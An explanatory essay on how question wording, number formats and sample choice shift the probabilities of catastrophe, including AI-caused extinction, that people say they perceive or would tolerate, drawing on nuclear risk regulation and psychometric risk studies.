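# How question wording changes the risk of catastrophe that people say they will tolerate

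## What tolerance, acceptance and consent mean

Surveys about dangerous technologies include questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how much it worries people and whether development should go ahead. Researchers have asked such questions about nuclear power and other hazards for decades, and now ask them about artificial intelligence (AI), where the catastrophe may be human extinction. The answers can shift a good deal with the wording, the format of the numbers and the benefits that a question mentions. People then cite the answers as evidence of what the public will put up with, though the questions are often about something else.

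A story by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, helps to separate the possible questions. A passenger is in a taxi with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The passenger estimates that jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

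The 1% is a perceived probability, meaning how likely a person says a catastrophe is. A tolerated probability is the highest probability of catastrophe that a person says they would accept for a stated benefit. The passenger doesn't give one, but the refusal implies that it is below 1% for saving five minutes. By refusing, the passenger also withholds consent, which is permission that makes it legitimate to impose a risk on the person who gives it.

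These can easily differ. Suppose one of the family is bleeding badly and the hospital is across the canal. The perceived probability is still 1%, but the tolerated probability may now be much higher. If the driver guesses this and jumps without asking, the passengers still have a complaint, because nobody asked them, even though they would have accepted the risk.

Häggström's position on AI shows that one person can think a risk is high, tolerate only a low one, and have given no consent. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" and would tolerate only a far lower risk, but doesn't give a figure. Häggström also charges that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sought consent from few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the company may be risking.

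Perceived probabilities get most of the attention. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a September 2026 resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views and brought experts' estimates to a much wider public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, had earlier said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. Axios said that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair as long as readers notice that it compares a perceived probability for AI with a tolerated probability for something else.

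*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes the risk people expect from the risk worth tolerating. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. The paper reports industry leaders' estimates of about 10% to 25%, then examines the highest probability that a benevolent social planner, an imagined decision-maker concerned with everyone's welfare, would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

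Many survey results do not directly answer a question of that kind. Respondents in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate how likely AI is to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two". They were later asked whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Someone who answered 5% and then chose "maintain" does not necessarily tolerate a 5% risk, because they may think that a pause would fail or may not have connected the two answers.

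### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

Nuclear regulators had to clarify these terms long before anyone polled the public about AI. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues. In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

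HSE distinguished "tolerability" from "acceptability". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerance is therefore conditional, so a person who tolerates a nearby reactor might stop tolerating it if inspections lapsed, even if the official probability of an accident stayed the same. A survey that asks what risk people would "accept" could be measuring either attitude, and unless the question states the conditions, the resulting percentage doesn't show what they were.

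Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued against the "de minimis" idea that a small enough risk needs no further justification, and held that nobody should judge a risk without considering the technology's benefits. HSE said that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that the average chance of dying as a result is around 1 in 10,000. People demand far lower levels, it said, for extra risks that others impose on them. HSE thought that the people who bear these imposed risks should share in the final judgement, and that society should reach it through public discussion and its representative institutions and legal processes; it did not suggest taking a number from a poll.

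The AI industry has no agreed figure for how much risk is tolerable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and says that regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes. It found no AI developer that stated a risk tolerance explicitly. Developers were setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. Ten months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one company's framework for describing dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with building a biological or nuclear weapon, without giving a maximum risk. The reviewers wanted the company to state one for each type of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity. An opinion survey looks like an inexpensive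 way to fill this gap, so we need to be strict about what a survey can measure.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter", after the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge. It is the maximum probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. Aaronson admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

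People have since used the term more loosely, for the probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI. In Häggström's retelling, Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development if the probability of extinction is under 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. The retelling changes both the bad outcome, from existential catastrophe (which need not kill everyone) to extinction, and the benefit, from a theory of quantum gravity to rescue from threats such as nuclear war. Someone could reasonably accept a different probability in each version.

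Readers also took the 2% for an estimate of the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson believed that the risk was "merely" 2%, and Aaronson replied in March 2023 in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. The earlier post had given only the probability Aaronson would tolerate. Asked for a perceived probability, Aaronson said that it "crucially depends on how you phrase the question". Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century well above 2%, and thought AI would probably be involved somehow, since it would be part of everything by then. The chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction was lower, at about 2%. This happened to match the tolerated probability, which probably added to the confusion. Aaronson also gave the race a similar or higher chance of playing a central role in saving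 humanity, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

### What small percentages add up to

Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by the probability that they die, so even a small probability of killing everyone means many expected deaths. With 8 billion people at risk, a probability of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, and Aaronson's 2% means 160 million.

People disagree about how much weight this multiplication deserves. Häggström takes 8,000 expected deaths very seriously, but does not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions. If the sum includes future people, and there could be 10¹⁶ of them (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate), the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates give trillions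 of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. By that reasoning, it would be wrong to cross a street, since any trip outdoors has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. Survey respondents who depart from the expected-deaths figure are therefore not necessarily mistaken.

Repetition raises a more practical problem. If one release of an AI system carries a probability p of catastrophe, humanity survives it with probability 1 − p. It survives n such releases, if the risks are independent, with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

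1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2% and n at 35, the total risk is about 51%. Häggström argues that if 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next and for every competitor's, and that after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk to 2% across 35 releases, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

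The 51% total assumes that the risks are independent. If all the systems share one uncertain safety method, surviving the early releases is some evidence that the method works, and the total risk is below 51%. If each system is more capable than the last, p may instead rise from release to release. In either case, "What probability of extinction would you accept?" has no definite meaning until the survey designer specifies whether the figure covers one release, one year or the whole enterprise.

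### Five tests for a survey

Suppose a survey asks what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate, and the typical answer is 1%. Five tests help show whether that figure describes anything about a society. Passing them would not make the figure consent, which Häggström thinks would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and a well-informed electorate. A survey that fails them gives even less reason to infer consent, because it may not have measured tolerance.

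1. Equivalent questions get the same answer. A 1% chance that everyone in the taxi dies and a 99% chance that everyone gets across alive are the same jump. If more passengers agree to it under the second description, that is a framing effect: a change in answers caused by describing the same facts differently. A related problem is anchoring, the pull that a number shown beforehand exerts on an estimate. The extinction slider in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* starts at 0%, which could hold answers down, and a question that opens by quoting Hinton's 10% to 20% could push them up (partly for a good reason, since an expert's estimate is evidence). When answers move like this, whoever drafts the question has some control over the result. The test applies only to questions that really are equivalent. Aaronson's different probabilities belonged to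 different events, so they are no sign of inconsistency.

2. Answers respond to probability and to stakes. Häggström would refuse the taxi driver at 1% and would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. A passenger who refused both with equal force would be reacting to the thought of the crash, and the answer would tell the driver nothing about a tolerable level. The same goes for the number of lives. A 1% risk to the four people in the car is 0.04 expected deaths; for 8 billion people, the probability that gives 0.04 expected deaths is five in a trillion. Few would insist on strict proportion, given the doubts about expected deaths and the much larger benefits that AI might bring. But if people name the same percentage for a carload and for the species, it is hard to believe that they took in the difference.

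3. Respondents understand the numbers. HSE tried to make one in a million vivid by comparing it to picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar, and listed yearly risks of death for comparison: about 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, 1 in 10 million from lightning. HSE also noticed that in ordinary speech "risky" often refers to how bad the outcome would be, as when a racehorse heads for a high fence, and not to how likely it is. So a respondent who calls AI "very risky" may have no probability in mind. The answer scale can get in the way as well. A slider that moves in steps of 1% forces anyone who thinks "one in a million" to choose between zero and a figure ten thousand times too high.

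4. Respondents believe that their answer has consequences. The taxi passenger knows that the driver is about to act on the reply. Häggström observes that in a Hollywood film you would probably say yes to the jump, and an online questionnaire may be closer to the film than to the taxi. People who expect nothing to follow have little reason to think hard, and can use the answer to express a mood or to annoy the technology companies. Belief in consequences brings a difficulty of its own, because a respondent who wants AI stopped then has a motive to understate what they would tolerate.

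5. The survey represents the people exposed to the risk. Fischhoff held that nobody should settle the acceptability of a risk without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Who answers can make a large difference. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power fell in the 40% to 60% band, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the gap, though the wording, the answer format and the date differed too. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, so even a well-drawn sample leaves open which figure speaks for the group. And extinction would reach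 people in every country, so a perfect sample of Americans would still leave out most of those at risk, along with young children and anyone not yet born.

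## Inferring tolerable risk from behaviour and from ratings of dread

Some researchers have tried to infer the risks people tolerate from their behaviour instead of asking them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, argued that society had already reached acceptable balances between the benefits and harms of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, the number of people who die from familiar technologies shows how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Preferences inferred from behaviour are called revealed preferences, while those inferred from what people say in surveys they would choose or pay are called stated preferences.

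### Starr's curves

Starr took death rates from accident records, estimated in dollars what each activity was worth to the average person, and plotted risk against benefit. Starr drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for risks that people cannot easily avoid, such as those of electric power. Because the curves lay about three orders of magnitude apart, Starr concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

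A rule like this would make it easy to set a limit on the risk from AI. Nobody can opt out of human extinction, so a regulator could take the risk people accept from a voluntary activity of similar value and divide it by 1,000.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and found that they did not support either result. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit on the involuntary curve, compared with a power of 1.8 on the voluntary curve. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio separates them. With those exponents, a 1,000-fold gap at one level of benefit would disappear at a benefit about five times larger.

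The estimates of benefit were also unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it, while Otway and Cohen valued it at $100 at most, based on the industry's output. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either, because they had so few points that moving one could change the fit a great deal. Starr's papers included proper caveats, but people who cited the numbers often left them out.

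The assumption that people accept existing risks is harder to fix. Starr pointed to driving, which became safer as more people took it up, until the risk levelled off near the risk of death from disease. Starr thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement of how much risk was acceptable. Otway and Cohen observed that while car use grew about sevenfold, real disposable income grew about fourfold, so perhaps people drove more because they could afford cars. Accident records show how many people died, but not what drivers thought the risk was or whether they would have paid for safer roads if offered them.

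### Asking how much safer

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people directly how much risk they found acceptable. Their 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and some of the members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, and describe it in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

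Respondents considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, bicycles, skiing, handguns, smoking, commercial aviation and nuclear power. One group rated only the benefits to society and the other only the risk of dying. They gave the lowest item a 10 and rated the rest relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as beneficial or risky as the lowest item. Both groups then said whether each item was too risky, was acceptable at present or could be riskier. Anyone who answered "too risky" also wrote how many times safer the item would have to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level of risk as one where extra safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity.

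Finally, respondents rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered how voluntary, immediate and new the risk is, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill or care can control it. They also covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

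About half of the judgements in 1978 were that an item should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right and 10% that it could be riskier. Starr's method requires people to accept the risks they live with, and these respondents did not accept many of theirs. They were a liberal and environmentally minded group, and the share of "too risky" judgements was only 26% in 2013, but even that is too high to treat current death rates as a record of what people accept. Starr was partly right about benefits. In 1978, the risk levels that respondents called acceptable rose modestly with perceived benefit (correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups), but this relationship had gone in 2013.

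League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of a business club ranked it eighth and a group of experts ranked it twentieth. In *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Respondents also estimated deaths in an average year and how much worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. An official reactor study of the time had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and had put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about two million to one. Respondents seem to have rated nuclear power by its worst year, which is reasonable if you doubt the official odds.

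### How nine scales become two dimensions

The researchers noticed that ratings on many of the nine scales were correlated. Hazards rated as voluntary, for example, also tended to be rated as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, as Fox-Glassman and Weber's figures illustrate.

1. Average each scale over all respondents. Nuclear power scored 5.28 out of 7 on dread and 5.97 on killing many at once, and bicycles scored 1.61 and 2.33. The result is a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns.

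2. Correlate every pair of columns. Dread and fatality correlated at 0.75, and the two knowledge scales at 0.85, so the nine columns hold much less than nine columns' worth of separate information.

3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from hazard to hazard, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Then find a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. If R is the nine-by-nine table of correlations, the weights v are the solutions of

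   Rv = λv

   with the two largest values of λ. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so the total is 9 and a factor's share is λ/9. The two values were 4.23 and 3.31, or 47% and 37% of the variation.

4. Correlate the original scales with each factor, and name the factor after the scales that fit it best. The first went with risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed. The second went with dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88), killing many at once (0.85), fatality (0.67) and involuntariness (0.65).

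5. Give each hazard a score on both factors and plot it as a point on a map.

Slovic's much-cited 1987 account called the two dimensions "unknown risk" and "dread risk". The names are the researchers' interpretation, and the characteristics grouped under each have changed. In 1978, voluntariness and control belonged almost entirely to the first factor, and gut-level dread was split between the two. The later version, now the usual one, puts lack of control and involuntariness under dread. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions in 1978. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity, though it still had the highest average dread rating.

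### What dread predicts

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread was the more important dimension for laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation. Experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the number of people a hazard kills in a year.

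The 2013 results cast doubt on the idea that people tolerate less of what they dread, and give little support to using a dread rating in place of a tolerated probability. Dread was still associated with higher perceived risk, but perceived risk no longer correlated significantly with how much safer respondents wanted a hazard to be (0.19 and 0.25 in the two groups, against 0.75 and 0.66 in 1978). Nuclear power ranked second for perceived risk, yet respondents wanted it only about 2.5 times safer, compared with five to eight times for cars and seven to twelve times for skiing. The study covered 75 people and 30 hazards, so each figure is weak evidence on its own.

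Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all, and an average adjustment of almost exactly 1, which Fox-Glassman and Weber took to mean that the present risk was acceptable. The average could also result from disagreement, since guns are a divisive subject in America. The averages are geometric means, so if one person wants a hazard to be ten times safer and another would accept it being ten times riskier, their average is 1.

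Both ratings are also relative to the respondent's own beliefs. A perceived risk of 64 means 6.4 times as risky as the hazard the respondent thought least risky, and "2.5 times safer" means 2.5 times safer than the respondent believes the hazard is now. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths in a bad year and someone who expects ten can both write 2.5. To turn either kind of answer into a tolerated probability, a researcher would also need the respondent's perceived probability, which these scales do not measure.

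### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the method looks successful because researchers average the ratings before they analyse them. Averaging cancels out carelessness and personal quirks, so correlations between averages are much higher than those between individual answers.

Slovic and colleagues had seen the drop in their own data. They correlated 95 laypeople's ratings of perceived risk with their other ratings of the 30 hazards, first across hazards, using average ratings, and then across people, one hazard at a time.

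| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards | Across people, mean over the hazards | Across people, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Potential to kill many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The square of the correlation between two ratings is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. By this measure, dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but typically for about 4% of the variation between people who rate the same hazard.

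Slovic and colleagues gave reasons to expect this. People use rating scales differently, and if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some rate it riskier than others. They pointed to a study by Gardner and others that deliberately recruited people likely to disagree, including environmentalists, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found in averaged data reappeared among its 367 respondents.

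Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, pointed out that the usual test of whether averaging inflates the fit changes two things at once. It replaces average ratings with individual ones, and it compares people instead of hazards. Researchers can separate the two effects by checking whether each person rates the hazards they dread more as riskier. In ratings from Santiago, Chile, both changes weakened the fit by similar amounts. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging inflates the fit, but it accounts for only part of the drop. Dread is still good evidence about why the public treats reactors differently from bicycles, but much weaker evidence about why one neighbour opposes a reactor and another doesn't. A survey about consent has to deal with these individual differences.

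### AI and the dread scales

To place AI on this map, researchers need ratings of dread, control, voluntariness and novelty. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters instead rated 18 AI risks for likelihood and impact. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely but much more damaging than economic or ethical ones. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales. Impact overlaps with the scales for fatality and for killing many at once, but these ratings don't show whether people dread the risks or think anyone is in control of them.

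In older studies, Slovic and colleagues found that genetic engineering, nuclear reactors and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Human extinction caused by AI would be new, involuntary, poorly understood and fatal to everyone, so it would probably score high on both too. If so, we should expect people to call it very risky and to want strict regulation, almost regardless of how likely they think it is.

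People also tend to see small accidents as warnings when a hazard is both dreaded and unfamiliar. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. A combination of the dread and unfamiliarity dimensions correlated at 0.92 with the students' answers. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the whole industry. A minor AI accident could have a similar effect, and the probability of catastrophe that people said they would tolerate in a survey a week earlier might then be out of date.

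The seven-point scales would leave little room to distinguish extinction from much smaller disasters, though. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents gave commercial aviation 6.00 for killing many people at once, slightly more than nuclear power. A plane crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, and extinction would kill 8 billion, yet extinction could score only one point higher.

### Limits that regulators have written down

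Fischhoff observed in 1982 that regulators typically set minimum requirements for building and running a hazardous plant without saying how safe they hoped it would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had just departed from this practice by adopting explicit safety goals.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples of numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate, they could expect one such failure every 20 years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes risks between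 these two levels as tolerable.

Regulators can set these limits without finding out what the public tolerates, even though the limits look like tolerated probabilities. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets such a limit for AI has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety should count, and choose how to treat uncertainty. Limits in other industries also reflect value judgements. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Regulators sometimes consult the public, but the resulting limit is still an official judgement about what is reasonable, and a resident near the plant may never have heard of it.

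These limits also give odd results when applied to extinction. Suppose a technology exposes everyone alive to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. That could mean about 8,000 people die every year, or that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies and otherwise nobody does. The risk to any one person is identical, so a limit on individual risk treats the two cases alike. Anyone who thinks the second is worse, because so many die at once or because no one would be left, needs a different kind of limit.

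### A catastrophe with no record

Starr's method relies on counting deaths, so it says little about catastrophes that have not happened. If a catastrophe has an annual probability p, the chance of going 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80, which is about 45% when p is 1% and still about 5% when p is 3.7%. Eighty years without a catastrophe therefore cannot show whether the annual risk is one in a billion or one in a hundred. The record is even less useful for extinction, because anyone alive to consult it will find that no extinction has occurred, however large the risk was. Starr's process of trial, error and correction cannot work for extinction either, because nobody would survive the first error to correct it.

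People's present behaviour is also weak evidence of how much risk they would tolerate. Someone who uses an AI model at work benefits from it, and giving it up would not noticeably change the chance of extinction. Their use of it shows that they find it worth having, but they could find it so whether they would tolerate a 5% chance of extinction or be appalled by a chance of one in a million.

The lack of a record also causes problems for written limits. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a very rare failure partly from components that fail often enough to count. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, reports that participants doubted whether such precise limits would work for AI. The most advanced systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and their uses are so varied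 that the risks are hard to estimate. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

That reply is right that regulators can choose a limit for a technology before it has a safety record, and they may be wise to do so. But the limit would be the regulators' choice, and to learn whether the people exposed would tolerate that much risk, we would still have to ask them about an event that none of them has ever seen.

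## Experiments on number formats, time spans and answer scales

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives an extreme example of how far extinction estimates can move. In the tournament, 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. For the survey, the institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions for comparison.

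When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalled at first wondering whether they could have just asked random people on the internet.

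Karger's team then surveyed the same people again, this time with a list of ten events and their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

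The new estimate for all causes is 750,000 times lower than the original 5%, and the new estimate for AI is 600,000 times lower than the original 2%. For AI, that is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270. Respondents received no information about extinction between the two estimates.

### Why the two answers differ

Karger's team changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change affected the answers. Question order may also have had an effect, since everyone gave a percentage first.

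People tend to enter whole numbers when asked to type a percentage. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in a percentage for the chance of human extinction within 50 years. About a third wrote 0 and a fifth wrote 1, but only 5% wrote a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who thought the chance was one in a million probably wrote 0 or 1.

The examples could work by anchoring, because a person who has just read "1 in 10 million" may write something close to it. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest examples, and several respondents gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger was unsure how to interpret these answers. The respondents may have had no idea how to judge such a small probability, or may have been using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low.

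People also use percentages this way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and did not think extinction was likely, then put the chance at about 15%. That number is fine as a description of Khan's mood but alarming as a probability to multiply by 8 billion lives.

But examples can also help people make better estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. On hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and revised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Anchoring alone would have pulled the guess towards 1 in 300,000, but Rodriguez went well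 past that and got closer to the true figure. This is one anecdote, and it depends on knowing something about stings and lightning, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of extinction.

Separating the explanations would require randomly assigning people to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples, and "1 in X" with examples. The institute's data cover only the first and last groups. Suppose people who filled in "1 in X" without examples gave a median of 1 in 2,000 for extinction from any cause. That is 100 times lower than 5%, or 1 in 20, so the format would account for a factor of 100 and the examples for the remaining factor of 7,500. The group that saw examples but answered in percentages would show whether the examples have the same effect in both formats.

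To distinguish anchoring from learning, researchers would also need to vary the list, so that the rarest event is 1 in 100 for some people and 1 in 10 million for others. If the median estimate of extinction is lower when the rarest event is less likely, the list largely determines the answer. Adding questions with known answers, such as deaths from stings, would show which list makes people more accurate.

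*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's outline of its plans after the tournament, lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities as a goal. It describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. If so, any survey about extinction partly creates the concern it measures. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, who collaborates with the institute, was leading a large experiment on low probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

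### Four ways to ask how deadly an illness is

The "1 in X" format caused problems long before anyone used it to ask about the risk of extinction. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people how deadly 20 illnesses and other conditions are. Each person answered one of four mathematically equivalent versions of the question, and the researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

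| What respondents estimated | Influenza | Heart attacks | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 393 | 13,011 | 10,889 |
| Deaths, given the number affected | 6 | 3,666 | 10,475 |
| Survivors for each person who dies | 26 | 131 | 160 |
| Survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 27,477 | 21,749 |
| *Rate from health statistics* | *6* | *16,250* | *37,500* |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate is about 210 times the lowest. Asking for survivors per death is nearly the same as asking for "1 in X" (the answer is X − 1), and it produced the lowest estimates and the largest errors. For cancer, the average answer amounts to about 620 survivors per death, while the health statistics of the time implied fewer than two. People seem to have felt that this kind of question called for a big number, and in this format a bigger number means a smaller risk.

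The "1 in X" format could therefore lower estimates of extinction risk even without examples. But a factor of 210 is far smaller than 750,000, so the examples probably caused much of the difference in the tournament survey. We can't be sure, because people know something about heart attacks, and that knowledge probably limits how much a format can change their answers. They have much less knowledge to base an estimate of extinction on, so the format could have a larger effect there.

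The order of the illnesses was far more stable than the estimates. Any two versions ranked the 20 conditions similarly, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.83, and every version agreed well with the ranking in the health statistics. The tournament survey has a similar pattern. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times their median for extinction by AI when they answered in percentages, and 2 times when they answered in the "1 in X" format. A survey might still show how people rank the risk from AI against other risks, even if it can't establish whether they put that risk at 2% or at 1 in 30 million.

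In a second experiment, Fischhoff and MacGregor told people the correct figures and unexpectedly asked them to recall those figures an hour later. The group whose estimates had been worst remembered the figures best, so people may be able to use a format even if it produces bad estimates.

### Reading a probability and producing one

Frequencies can make the same risk look larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)* asks readers whether they would rather take a treatment with a 5% chance of death, a 1 in 20 chance, or one that kills 5 of every 100 people who take it. The three risks are equal, but readers may react to them differently. The paper advises against asking people to compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some think the larger number means the larger risk. Someone who makes that mistake when filling in the X in "1 in X" would write a bigger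 number to express more worry, and the researchers would record a smaller probability.

In a 1997 study by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. They apparently paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

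Number formats also affect professionals' judgments of risk. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists case summaries of real hospital patients with mental disorders and asked them to judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Those who answered on a frequency scale (such as 10 out of 100) gave lower estimates on average than those who answered on a probability scale (such as 10%). Yet at any given likelihood, clinicians thought a patient more dangerous when it was expressed as a frequency. When the researchers supplied the figure, "2 out of 10" also seemed much riskier than "20%".

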